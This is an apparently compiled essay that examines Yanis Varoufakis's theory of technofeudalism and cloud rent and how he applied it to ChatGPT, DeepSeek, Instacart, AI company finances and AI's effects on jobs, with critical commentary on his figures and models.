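# Yanis Varoufakis on ChatGPT and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

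## His theory of cloud capital and his first remarks on ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

Yanis Varoufakis is a Greek economist and politician who was Greece's finance minister from January to July 2015, during its debt crisis. Varoufakis (2023) argued in *Technofeudalism* that the big technology companies have already replaced capitalism with a system he calls technofeudalism, in which the main source of wealth and power is the rent they charge for access to their platforms. He built the theory around companies like Amazon and Facebook. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) famous, came out in November 2022, about five months before the book reached proofs. He has been fitting AI into the theory ever since.

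### Profit, rent and two kinds of machine

The argument depends on a few terms that he takes from Marx and uses strictly. A commodity is a good or service produced for sale in a market, so a loaf that a baker makes for the family is not one. Capital is anything people have made in order to produce other things, which includes a plough or a fishing rod but not a sword. Profit is what the owner of capital keeps after selling commodities and paying for wages and materials. Rent is a payment for access to something the owner controls, and the owner can collect it without having helped to make anything.

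Capital also gives its owner power over people. Varoufakis illustrates this with the story of Thomas Peel, an Englishman who sailed to Western Australia in 1829 with 350 workers, tools, seeds and £50,000. The workers found plenty of land, so they left Peel and farmed for themselves. Peel still had the tools and the money but could no longer command anyone. In Britain the same tools would have given him that power, because the enclosures (the privatisation of common land) had left labourers with nothing to live on but wages.

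Varoufakis describes cloud capital as having power without producing commodities. It consists of physical equipment, such as servers, cables and sensors, and the algorithms that run on it. In *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (2026), a long essay for his Marxist critics, he calls ordinary machinery a "produced means of commodity production" and cloud capital a "produced means of behavioural modification". The same server can be either. It is ordinary capital when Amazon rents out storage space on it, or when Netflix or OpenAI sells a subscription that runs on it. It is cloud capital when it recommends a book to you on amazon.com. So the classification depends on what the owner does with the machine, and very little on its engineering.

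Cloud rent is what the owner of cloud capital collects. The simplest case is Apple's App Store, where Apple keeps 30 percent of a developer's sales. In WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), the interviewer suggested that this makes Apple like a shopping mall. Varoufakis answered that a mall charges a fixed rent, whereas Apple's cut grows with sales, like a feudal lord's share of the harvest. The distinction is weaker than he makes it sound, because many mall leases also take a percentage of a shop's sales.

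His theory also depends on the claim that these platforms are not markets at all. He told Lichtenberg (2024), in *Did capitalism already die and nobody noticed?*, that buyers in any market can at least talk to one another, even if there is only one seller. On Amazon, an algorithm determines who sees what and who meets whom. He compares this system to a privately owned version of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency.

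### The Alexa loop

His favourite example of behaviour modification is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Putting together the versions in the book and the 2026 essay, the loop runs like this:

1. You ask Alexa to play a song, switch off the lights or order milk. Every request tells the system something about you, so you are training it.
2. The system makes suggestions that you like, and prompts you for more information. You begin to trust it.
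3. Because you trust it, you let it choose much of what you see and hear. At this point, he argues, it starts to shape your tastes as well as follow them.
4. It recommends a particular product and offers to order it. You agree, usually without looking anywhere else.
5. Amazon keeps part of the price. Your purchase, and your review if you write one, make the next suggestion better.

The underlying technique is reinforcement learning. A reward function scores how well the algorithm meets its engineers' goal, and a separate learning rule uses that score to adjust the algorithm and improve its performance. Television advertisers could also create desires in viewers, but they could not receive viewers' responses or take their orders through the advertisement itself.

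Suppose an electric bicycle sells for €1,000. By his figure of up to 40 percent, Amazon keeps up to €400 as cloud rent. That can leave the manufacturer with €600 to pay for parts, wages and the factory. He calls the manufacturer a "vassal capitalist" because it still employs workers and makes the bicycle but gives up much of its margin to a company that made no part of it.

Varoufakis's figure for the cut varies widely. In an essay for the online magazine UnHerd, Varoufakis (2023) wrote that it is "usually" 40 percent. In The Globe and Mail's *How we became digital serfs*, a podcast from the spring of 2024, it was 20 to 40 percent, and in an interview with the podcast Soonish (2024) on 5 July 2024 it was 10 to 40 percent. At 10 percent, Amazon takes €100 on the bicycle. An ordinary bicycle shop also keeps a good part of the sticker price, so the size of the cut does not by itself show that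 the money is rent. Some of what Amazon charges its sellers also pays for storage and delivery, which cost Amazon money to provide.

When Soonish asked for numbers, he conceded that no statistics separate cloud rent from profit, because companies' accountants lump the two together. In April, however, he had told WIRED that cloud rent was draining 35 to 40 percent of GDP. He told Soonish that around 1800 profits made up only 3 percent of value added, yet capitalism was already displacing feudalism. This comparison is a fair reason not to dismiss a small share, but it also makes the theory very hard to test, since almost any share of cloud rent would be compatible with it.

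Varoufakis's claim that the system starts to change what people want is the step in his theory that most needs evidence. His evidence is largely personal. He told Soonish that Amazon's book recommendations had never let him down, and in the Democracy in Question? episode *Yanis Varoufakis on "Technofeudalism"* he put Spotify's success rate with him at 80 or 90 percent. These are signs that the systems predict his taste well, as a good bookseller who knew him could, but they don't show that the systems change his taste, as his theory requires.

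### Cloud serfs and cloud proles

He calls users cloud serfs because their reviews and clicks are unpaid. Someone who posts on X, rates a product or lets Google Maps track their phone through traffic is improving a machine that somebody else owns. He applies the term even to people who enjoy doing this, and told The Globe and Mail that he is a "willing and happy serf" himself.

Cloud proles, short for proletarians, are paid workers whom algorithms direct, such as Amazon warehouse workers with wrist-worn tracking devices, Uber drivers, and people doing piecework at home through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Varoufakis says a factory hand from Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* would recognise their situation, which he does not think is new in kind. He thinks it is unprecedented, however, for a form of capital to grow through the free labour of its own customers.

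Snow, one of the critics Varoufakis answers, objects that users, unlike serfs, can leave. Varoufakis replies that this freedom is formal, much as Marx said of the worker's freedom to quit, and that users have more to lose by leaving every time they post. For example, he has more than a million followers on X and would start again with about ten if he moved to the rival network Bluesky. That is a real loss, but someone who uses X only to read would lose far less. When Cadwalladr (2023) asked for a comment in *Long interview with Carole Cadwalladr, for the Observer/Guardian, on my Technofeudalism*, Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, rejected the feudal label outright but agreed that the power of the big technology companies no longer looks like capitalism.

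### Morozov's objection

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, does not think any of this amounts to a new economic system. He argues that if Google produces search results as commodities, it is a regular capitalist firm that invests heavily in machinery and uses it to make a product. Varoufakis replied in August 2026 that search results are not commodities, however useful people find them, because Google does not sell them to the people who search. The machines that produce them are therefore not ordinary capital.

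This answers Morozov's wording but not most of his objection, because advertisers pay Google for access to the people who are searching. Varoufakis acknowledges this earlier in the same essay, where he describes how commercial television gave programmes away to sell viewers' attention, and how Google and Facebook later sold advertisers a much more precise version of the same thing. In the 2023 book, he also writes of the algorithm "selling our attention to others". By his own definition, then, access to users is a commodity, and a search engine produces it.

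He thinks the television comparison fails because a broadcaster cannot hold a separate conversation with each viewer and learn from the replies. He adds, following the writer Cory Doctorow, that an advertising agency was on its clients' side, whereas Google can act against them. A business that gets even 10 percent of its revenue through Google finds it ruinous to leave, so Google can push it down the rankings and charge it to climb back up. Both points are about how much power Google has, but a company can have enormous power over its customers and still be selling them something, which Marxists already call monopoly. Amazon's cut of the bicycle is a better example for him than Google's advertising, because Amazon takes a share of somebody else's sale.

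### What he said about ChatGPT

Varoufakis said little about ChatGPT in its first two years. DiEM25, the European political movement he founded in 2016, held a livestream, *E76*, in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He and the movement's coordinating team discussed how AI might affect jobs, activism and the way governments make decisions.

The book was in proof by the end of that April. It is about what laptops and smartphones, together with the central banks' response to the 2008 financial crisis, have already done to capitalism. In the preface, Varoufakis tells readers that it is not about chatbots taking their jobs or autonomous robots threatening their lives.

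ChatGPT appears in the third chapter, where he discusses the fear of a "singularity", which he defines as the moment when a machine becomes conscious. In films, the machine then usually decides to destroy or enslave its makers. He writes that Alexa and ChatGPT are "nowhere near" this point. They can pretend to be sentient but are not, and "arguably, can never be". He says this hardly matters, because anyone with a modest budget can buy a weapon that recognises faces and chooses whom to kill, and nobody in its path will care whether it is sentient. He sees Alexa and similar devices as dangerous because they have great power over what people do and very few people own them. He is willing to call that a singularity too, in the simpler sense that people have made something that then controls them.

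He also argues that technology alone cannot bring about such a moment. A steam engine in ancient Egypt, he says, would have ended up as a curiosity in the ruler's palace. It transformed Britain because the enclosures had come first. Similarly, he argues, politicians first let private companies fence off the internet, which had begun as a public network, and the inventions followed, from Google's search engine to "today's AI applications". He presents AI as a late product of a change that had already happened.

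Most of the passage on ChatGPT reappeared, nearly word for word, in the UnHerd essay of 25 September 2023. Varoufakis left out the mention of weapons and the suggestion that machines can never be sentient. He also changed the motive he attributed to the people who build these systems from "curiosity and profit-seeking" to "curiosity and rent-seeking", which fits his theory.

This mostly does not address what people fear about AI. Many worry that machines will become too capable for anyone to control, which could happen without the machines being conscious, as his own example of the weapon shows. He worries instead about power in the hands of a few owners, which is a serious concern, but he explains how that works only for Alexa. In 2023 OpenAI earned its money from subscriptions and from charging developers to use its models, and took no cut of what ChatGPT's users bought. He put the chatbot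 and the shopping assistant in one sentence as if they worked alike, but later distinguished them in *Yanis Varoufakis on Cloud Capital vs AI*, a video about the events of January 2025.

Varoufakis did not comment on ChatGPT in press interviews after the book with Cadwalladr (which he posted on 4 October 2023), García Vega (2023, *El Pais long interview on my TECHNOFEUDALISM*, 20 October), Lichtenberg (11 February 2024) or WIRED (22 April 2024). He talked about Amazon, Facebook and X instead.

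He said a little more on podcasts. In the spring of 2024 he told a Globe and Mail podcast that he did not fear an AI that would destroy humanity as in *The Terminator*. His worst case was *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people alive as a source of energy, and his best was *Star Trek*, with everything automated and no private property. He expected neither extreme. *The Matrix* is an odd choice, because in the book he had listed it among the stories that distract people with a "non-existent threat". He also said on the podcast that in his *Matrix* scenario even Elon Musk ends up a slave of the machine, which seems to conflict with Varoufakis's usual view that the machines serve their owners.

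On 5 July 2024 Varoufakis told Soonish that AI's effects on jobs and copyright were "very important" but "peripheral" to the main transformation, the rise of cloud capital. Later in the interview he used "AI algorithms" and "cloud capital" interchangeably. By August 2026 he was treating AI as "a massive escalation" of cloud capital's power to extract rent.

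## Why he calls ChatGPT an ordinary product and expects the AI bubble to burst

James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks Varoufakis focused on the wrong technology. In *Servants of the Tech Moguls?*, a review of *Technofeudalism* in The Dispatch, he counts nearly three dozen mentions of Alexa and only a couple of ChatGPT. He writes that Alexa has been an expensive failure for Amazon, and that people ask it for songs and weather forecasts but it persuades them to do very little. He suspects that Varoufakis says little about ChatGPT because generative AI "makes hash" of the whole theory.

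The book was in proof by April 2023, which explains some of the omission. Pethokoukis also doesn't explain why generative AI should undo the theory. He comes closest when he says that the big companies are competing intensely to advance a very valuable technology, which is how capitalist firms are supposed to behave.

Varoufakis answered the point about Alexa in his August 2026 essay, because Snow had made it too. He calls Alexa's losses an "accounting mirage". He says Amazon sells the devices for less than they cost to make, and its accountants don't credit Alexa with the money from purchases it steers people to. That is possible, but Pethokoukis's complaint is about what people do with the device. If they rarely buy anything through it, there is little hidden rent for the accountants to miss, and Varoufakis gives no figure for how much they buy.

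He concedes more about ChatGPT. He agrees that it doesn't work like Alexa, but argues that this is a problem for OpenAI rather than for him.

### The DeepSeek video

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a free chatbot that Varoufakis rated as good as OpenAI's, and American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. He explained the crash in *Yanis Varoufakis on Cloud Capital vs AI*. OpenAI sells answers to people's prompts, usually by subscription. A subscription is a commodity, so a rival can undercut it, as DeepSeek did by charging nothing. Amazon doesn't charge a subscription for Alexa. It makes money there by guiding people to purchases and keeping part of the price, and a cheaper language model doesn't threaten that income. DeepSeek therefore hurts OpenAI, which he thinks had invested "foolishly", but not Amazon.

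This follows from his definitions, but it applies to only part of ChatGPT. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and by Varoufakis's reasoning about Google's search results, the answers they get are not commodities. He has trouble applying the distinction himself. In the same video he describes DeepL, a German translation company, as one of Europe's few "morsels of cloud capital", although he is talking about translations it sells.

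Several of the video's facts are wrong or doubtful:

- **"Always open source."** Varoufakis says the underlying code of all AI companies was always open, and that only the training data made their models private. Companies did publish a lot of their research, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4's code or its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it). DeepSeek mattered to developers because it let them download the weights.
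- **The Google memo of "2017".** He means a memo from 2023. Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated it inside the company that April, according to Fortune (2023), and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In 2017 OpenAI had no language model to sell. Varoufakis also quotes a line about OpenAI having no "firewall", where Sernau wrote of a "moat", the business term for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Sernau complains in the memo of OpenAI's "current closed policy", which contradicts the claim about open source.
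- **Elon Musk's foresight.** Varoufakis credits Musk with seeing the folly of selling AI as a commodity. Musk's own company was already selling access to its chatbot, Grok, through paid subscriptions to X.

The memo is still the best statement of the argument. Sernau wrote that outsiders with $100 and a small model were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a model about forty times the size. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality. He thought Meta was the one clear winner, because outside developers were improving its leaked model for free. Varoufakis doesn't mention this last point, though it is close to what he says about cloud serfs.

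### AI's two faces

A year later, Varoufakis (2026) turned the distinction into a forecast in a column for UnHerd on 12 February. He wrote that AI has two faces, like the Roman god Janus. One is AI sold as a subscription, which he compared to a newspaper subscription or a car lease. The other is AI built into platforms to raise cloud rent. He argued that AI is both a bubble and about to prove the doubters wrong. He called the subscription business "a bubble about to burst" and predicted that AI inside platforms would come through the crash unharmed.

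His main reason is that the costs of large language models grow exponentially while subscription revenue grows "more or less linearly". For example, a hypothetical company might start with costs of $10 billion that double every year and revenue of $20 billion that rises by $10 billion every year. In the third year both reach $40 billion. In the fourth, costs are $80 billion and revenue is $50 billion. If both trends are real and continue, every such company eventually fails, even if its revenue starts far above its costs.

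In the August essay he adds that Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of their older businesses, whereas OpenAI has no such income and will run out of money unless it starts making money by modifying behaviour. He also thinks the big companies learned from DeepSeek that any start-up could wipe out their AI profits overnight, so they turned to rents that they could lock in. He argues that companies that go on selling AI as a commodity must make the same switch or "perish".

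He doesn't say when any of this will happen, or what level of revenue or profit would count as evidence against it. In the column, he also doesn't distinguish a collapse in share prices from a collapse in the business of selling AI. Share prices could collapse while that business continues, much as online shopping survived the dot-com crash of 2000.

### Assistants that are hard to leave

Varoufakis expects the rents to come from a much better Alexa that talks like a person, remembers years of your purchases, moods and disappointments, keeps you company, and learns how far it can push you before you object. He predicts that people will depend on it so much that switching to a competitor's will feel more like a divorce than like trying another shop, and "at that point," he writes, "all hope that market competition has a future dies."

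Part of this account comes from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, whose private comments Varoufakis prints in the August essay. Assange says that people's posts and searches are thin, noisy data, and that a system that can ask questions will learn more than one that only watches. He compares this with the chess program that stopped studying human games, played against itself and surpassed three thousand years of human chess in a day. Varoufakis uses the chess example in the column but leaves out Assange's caveat that chess is a "toy world" where the program can see everything; an assistant can't play millions of practice games against its user.

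His prediction about attachment is plausible, but it creates a problem for the rest of his argument. The assistant is hard to leave because it remembers people and keeps them company, and ChatGPT can do both. If people grow that attached to an AI that talks to them, then ChatGPT's subscribers are locked in too, and OpenAI is much safer from DeepSeek than he says. If they switch as soon as something cheaper comes along, he has less reason to expect them to stay with Alexa.

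He also argues from cost, using the idea of a natural monopoly. This is an industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could, usually because the fixed costs are so large. His example is water, because nobody lays a second set of pipes under a city. He says a handful of companies own the data centres used for AI, and every start-up has to rent from them. He cites an estimate by the research group Synergy that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of global cloud capacity.

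But three companies with two-thirds of a market are an oligopoly, and they compete with one another in a way that water companies don't. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his praise of DeepSeek for beating Silicon Valley on a small budget. Both could be true if building a good model is cheap but serving millions of customers is expensive, and the accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, suggest this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company blamed an operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. It is now building up its own infrastructure. But renting out servers is ordinary commodity production by Varoufakis's definition, so if the owners of data centres end up with most of the money from AI, that money will be capitalist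 profit.

Pethokoukis thinks people stay with platforms because they like them. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who says that alternatives are "only a click away", so companies have to give users what they want. He adds that people would have to be paid hundreds or thousands of dollars a year to give these services up. Varoufakis's answer to Snow, that every post gives users more to lose by leaving, applies here too. Varoufakis also cites the investor Peter Thiel, who, in Varoufakis's summary, told founders that a start-up that fails to enclose its users will never attract the money to grow. The sums that Pethokoukis mentions don't show which view is right, since people who love a service and people who are stuck with it would both ask a lot to quit.

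### Instacart

The column's one worked example of AI raising rents today is Instacart, an American company that takes online grocery orders for thousands of shops. Varoufakis says it practises "perfect price optimization". A seller who knew that a customer would pay $5 for eggs priced at $3.99 could charge $5 and keep the $1.01 difference, which economists call consumer surplus. According to Varoufakis, Instacart records every customer's behaviour, captures this surplus, makes prices impossible to compare and lets shops collude without knowing it. He says every major retailer in the United States now does the same.

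His source is a documentary by More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation that investigated Instacart with two other groups. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, the researchers had 437 volunteers fill identical baskets at the same moment, from five Safeway and Target stores, and send in screenshots. They could use 193 of the submissions. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. One Safeway in Washington listed a dozen eggs at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total price of a basket varied by about 7 percent.

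Varoufakis is right that Instacart showed people different prices and made comparison harder, but the researchers did not find that it tailored those prices to each person. Differences in what people paid by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart were small and not statistically significant. Shoppers fell into a few groups, seven at a Target in Saint Paul, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to the tests at random. Under random assignment, a shopper who would pay $5 for the eggs is as likely to see $3.99 as anyone else.

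The evidence is limited because the volunteers were not a representative sample and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Instacart also said that food brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets discounts. Even random tests help a shop learn how much it can charge everyone, and Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise sales by 1 to 3 percent. That increase is valuable in the grocery business but far short of perfect price optimisation. Instacart said ten retailers were running the tests.

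Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how large this charge should be. This fits his theory better than anything he says about the case. A company that adds its own charge to another company's goods without asking looks much more like his collector of cloud rent, although Instacart also fetches the groceries.

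Instacart stopped the price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the investigators published. In a statement quoted in BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*, it said that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, "period". However, Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that shops and brands may still test discounts on different customers, who can then pay different amounts. Varoufakis was still describing the pricing in the present tense seven weeks after Instacart had dropped it, and did so again in August. He called the system "unseen" and "irresistible", but volunteers had recorded it in screenshots, and bad publicity was enough to stop the tests.

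Regulators are now investigating whether companies personalise prices, as he assumes they do. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Walmart and Delta, to explain how they set prices and whether they use personal data to do so. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the order is a request for information, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The delivery company DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, and antitrust specialists quoted in Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* expect regulators to scrutinise the deal.

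### How the forecast stands

Ten months after the column, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both live mainly by selling access to AI, were in very different condition.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This twelvefold rise was far from linear, and all of it came after DeepSeek had supposedly destroyed the market. Growth in the latest quarters was a little closer to the linear growth he describes. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies that quarterly revenue rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Costs rose faster than revenue in the third quarter, turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

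That loss is about 3 percent of revenue, and Anthropic's costs for the quarter included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are debt that lenders can exchange for shares. The net loss is therefore weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable. Anthropic's spending commitments are better evidence for Varoufakis's view. They come to $895 billion, and the $70 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can meet these commitments if it keeps growing, but it would be in serious trouble if growth stopped.

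OpenAI's revenue has already stopped growing, at least for now. Landymore (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts it at an annual rate of $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and 20 percent below target. The company's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. The poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, which insiders blame, can't explain October's results because the model came out on 17 November. The news set off a fall in technology shares, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). Varoufakis predicted this combination of stalled sales and far higher costs.

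His explanation fits less well. He expected free models to ruin OpenAI, but Anthropic, which charges for the same kind of commodity, has overtaken it instead. Business customers evidently change suppliers, so he is right that the market for AI models is competitive. So far, though, the money has moved from one seller to another and stayed in the industry.

Varoufakis could still be proved right, because customers would have little reason to keep paying if free models became just as good, as Sernau warned. Anthropic's prices are already under some pressure. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

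The other thing to watch is whether chatbot makers seek rents, as he says they must. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion. Advertising is growing fast but makes up only about 6 percent of the company's revenue, and ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users. Advertising is also an awkward case for his theory, as it is with Google, because the advertiser is buying something. A commission on purchases made through ChatGPT would fit much better, because OpenAI would take a share of someone else's sale, as Amazon does.

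## What he says AI will do to jobs, wages and bargaining power

In *La ilusión de la productividad de la IA*, a column that newspapers in several countries printed from September onwards, Varoufakis (2026) argues that AI will devastate capitalism even if it makes people more productive than anyone can imagine. The debate about an AI bubble is largely about productivity. Optimists expect AI to raise it enormously and pessimists doubt that, but both assume that the answer will decide whether the investment pays off. Varoufakis calls this assumption the "AI productivity illusion".

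He starts from creative destruction, the economists' term for new industries replacing old ones. Cars ruined saddlers and farriers but gave work to car makers, road builders, mechanics and petrol-station staff. From the steam engine to the smartphone, he says, new technology destroyed whole trades but also widened markets, so both the quantity of goods and their total value in money grew. He thinks AI may do the same in China, at least for a while, because companies there combine it with robots and make more goods. In the West, companies mostly use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in service workplaces such as law firms, hospitals and back offices.

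There he expects AI to shrink markets in two ways. First, it will eliminate many jobs and create far fewer, mainly in instructing AI, checking its output and running new equipment. Varufakis (2026), in *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity*, the Czech version of the column, lists paralegals, programmers, translators, accountants, architects, mathematicians and teachers among those who will lose their jobs. Second, platforms with AI assistants will take over more of the trade between buyers and sellers and turn the sellers' profits into cloud rent. The owners will spend this rent on better assistants, which will collect more rent. Eventually, total wages and the profit rate of ordinary companies will collapse. He thinks no liberal government could stop this by creating money, paying a basic income at a politically feasible level, or even imposing a wealth tax that the techlords couldn't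 easily avoid.

Varoufakis's claim about jobs is older than his theory of technofeudalism. Around 2017, The Independent quoted him as saying that, for the first time since capitalism began, new technology "is going to destroy a lot more jobs than it creates". The United States and the European Union both had more people in work in 2024 than in 2017. That doesn't prove him wrong, since today's AI can do far more than the AI of 2017.

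### Tasks per hour and money per hour

Varoufakis's argument in the column depends on distinguishing two measures of productivity. He thinks AI is already an immense success if productivity means the number of tasks people complete per hour of work, but will probably be a disaster if it means the money value they produce per hour.

Suppose a law firm spends 10 hours on a contract and sells it for €1,000. With AI the contract takes one hour, and competition has pushed the price down to €50. The firm now produces ten times as many contracts per hour, but its revenue per hour has halved from €100 to €50.

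Official statistics would show a tenfold rise in productivity here, not a fall, because they correct output for price changes and so would value the contract at the old €1,000. Statisticians find it hard to track prices in services like law, though, and might miss part of the gain. The client has the same contract and an extra €950, which pays somebody else's wages when the client spends it. In *Robotize this*, a review of a book that predicts catastrophe in the labour market, Kapanadze (2026) argues more generally that if people and machines do more in less time, society can either consume more or work less.

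Revenue per hour also falls only if the price falls by a larger proportion than the hours. If both had fallen by nine-tenths, the contract would cost €100 and the firm would still earn €100 an hour. For the price to fall to €50, the lawyers have to accept less, perhaps because many of them are competing for the little work that is left. That could well happen, but then lower pay is one of the causes of the falling money value, whereas in the column it is a result.

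Cloud rent has the opposite effect on his measure. Suppose a platform takes over the sale, keeps the price at €1,000 and passes only €50 to the law firm. That hour of work now brings in €1,000, because GDP includes what the platform earns. The lawyers are as badly off as before, but the other €950 goes to the platform instead of disappearing.

The column relies on Marx's principle that only human labour creates value. In *Marksistička ekonomija u doba veštačke inteligencije*, published the same week, Varoufakis (2026) describes how Chinese Marxists apply this principle to AI. They think American services are losing the ability to generate surplus value (what workers produce beyond their own wages) as they shed workers, and that the techlords are taking a growing share of the surplus from industries that still make things. In China, they see AI companies automating whole supply chains and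 offering their software to even the smallest manufacturers for next to nothing. They expect that once production needs almost no labour, goods will have little exchange value but will be as useful as ever, and an age of abundance will begin.

The price falls here as it did with the €50 contract, but this time the fall is good news. If cheap goods can enrich China, a fall in contract prices isn't enough by itself to ruin America. The difference must lie in who owns the AI and who gets the savings. The simplest form of Marx's principle doesn't produce the column's result either. Under it, a contract that needs a tenth of the labour should be worth a tenth as much, or €100, which leaves value per hour unchanged.

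His worry about jobs still stands despite these objections. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Leam (2026) describes economic scenarios from Anthropic. The most extreme combines growth of 15.4 percent a year with unemployment of 12 percent, and 18 percent among "cognitive" workers. A country in that scenario would grow richer very fast while millions of people lost their income. Leam also complains that few economists ask what higher productivity will be for, which is close to Varoufakis's question, "more of what?"

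### The predator and prey model

In the August essay, Varoufakis tries to show that the system can only end in collapse. He builds on Marx's theory that profit rates tend to fall as companies use more machines. The profit rate is surplus value divided by spending on machines and wages. A company that spends €50 on machines and €50 on wages, and gets €50 of surplus value from its workers, has a profit rate of 50 percent. If it then has to spend €150 on machines to get the same surplus, the rate drops to 25 percent.

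Varoufakis divides the economy into a productive department, where workers create all the value, and a technofeudal department, which creates none and lives on cloud rent. He then follows two rates. One is the profit rate in the productive department (π), and the other is cloud rent as a share of what platform owners spend on machines and wages (ρ). Each has a threshold, marked with a star:

```
dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)
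dρ/dt = β(π* − π)
```

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two rates change, and α and β are positive constants. The profit rate rises whenever the rent rate is above its threshold, because high rents draw capital out of production and into platforms. The rent rate falls whenever the profit rate is above its threshold, because platform owners have then built too much cloud capital. Together the equations produce a cycle of four phases:

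| Phase | Profit rate | Rent rate | What happens, in his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | Rises | Platforms grow at the expense of production |
| 2 | Rises | Rises | Both departments grow |
| 3 | Rises | Falls | Cloud rent has drained demand, and production regains ground |
| 4 | Falls | Falls | Both departments are in recession |

After phase 4 the cycle begins again. He compares it to predators eating most of their prey, starving, and multiplying once the prey has recovered.

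With fixed thresholds, these equations never lead to collapse. They describe the motion of a frictionless pendulum, so every cycle is as large as the last. The collapse comes entirely from two added hypotheses, that both thresholds fall as cloud capital grows and platforms need less paid labour. The centre of the cycle then moves towards zero, but nothing in the equations makes the swings smaller. If the thresholds fell slowly to zero, profits and rents would keep swinging above and below zero, and would be positive about half the time.

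His argument that the thresholds must fall is weak. For the profit threshold, he compares the share of platform owners' spending that goes on cloud capital (γ) with the percentage by which rents grow when cloud capital grows by 1 percent (η). His algebra correctly shows that the rent rate rises when η is greater than γ, but in the explanation that follows, he says it rises when γ is greater than η. He also argues that the threshold must fall because γ and η will both increase in the long run, but if both increase, we still don't know which will be greater. He offers no calculation for the rent threshold.

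Varoufakis (2026) makes another slip in *Can we escape AI slavery*, his February column about AI's two faces. He names the capitalist sector and then the technofeudal one, and writes that value is "created in the latter and usurped by the former". Read literally, this means that platforms create value and capitalists usurp it, the reverse of his theory. He clearly didn't mean it, but the sentence is still in the copy on his website.

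The same column gives a simpler reason to expect collapse. Platforms rely on unpaid users and employ few people for their size, so as cloud rent grows, society has less to spend, other companies sell less, and the platforms eventually have less to take. Keynes made a similar argument about wages, and Mitchell applies it to the present in *AI is fast becoming another control tool of capitalism*. One firm can raise its profits by cutting wages, but if every firm does so, workers can't afford what the firms are selling. This argument about spending is more persuasive than the equations, provided that the platform owners don't spend the rent themselves.

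### Does cloud rent drain the economy?

In April 2024 Varoufakis told WIRED that, by his own calculations, cloud rent was taking 35 to 40 percent of GDP out of circulation, and that investment was low as a result. He didn't show the calculations, and the figure can't be right. Even at his highest rate, 40 percent of the price, platforms would have to handle sales worth 88 to 100 percent of GDP, and GDP includes hospital treatment, schooling and new motorways. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2023, which is roughly 6 percent of American GDP even counting every iPhone and every sale abroad as rent. He may have mixed up two numbers, since six months earlier he had told García Vega that Amazon generally takes 40 percent of the sticker price.

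A much smaller rent could still hurt demand if the money left circulation. In 2025 he told Equal Times, a labour news site, that Amazon's cut "doesn't go back into production", and that this leaves too little spending and pushes central banks to create money. But in the same interview he said that only the owners of cloud capital invested in machinery between 2009 and 2022. He also wrote in the September column that the techlords reinvest their rent.

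They are certainly spending now. By some estimates in Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025), data centres accounted for almost all American economic growth in the first half of 2025. In *Yes*, DeLong (2025) thought the United States would probably have been in recession without optimism about AI. Storm, an economist who expects the bubble to burst, puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion between 2026 and 2030 and says AI companies will have to borrow enormous sums to pay for it. A company that borrows to build puts more money into the economy than it takes from its customers, and much of that money goes to builders, electricians and chip makers. AI is therefore adding to demand for now. If Storm is right, demand could fall sharply later, but the cause would be a halt in investment, which is a familiar kind of capitalist crisis.

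### Bargaining power

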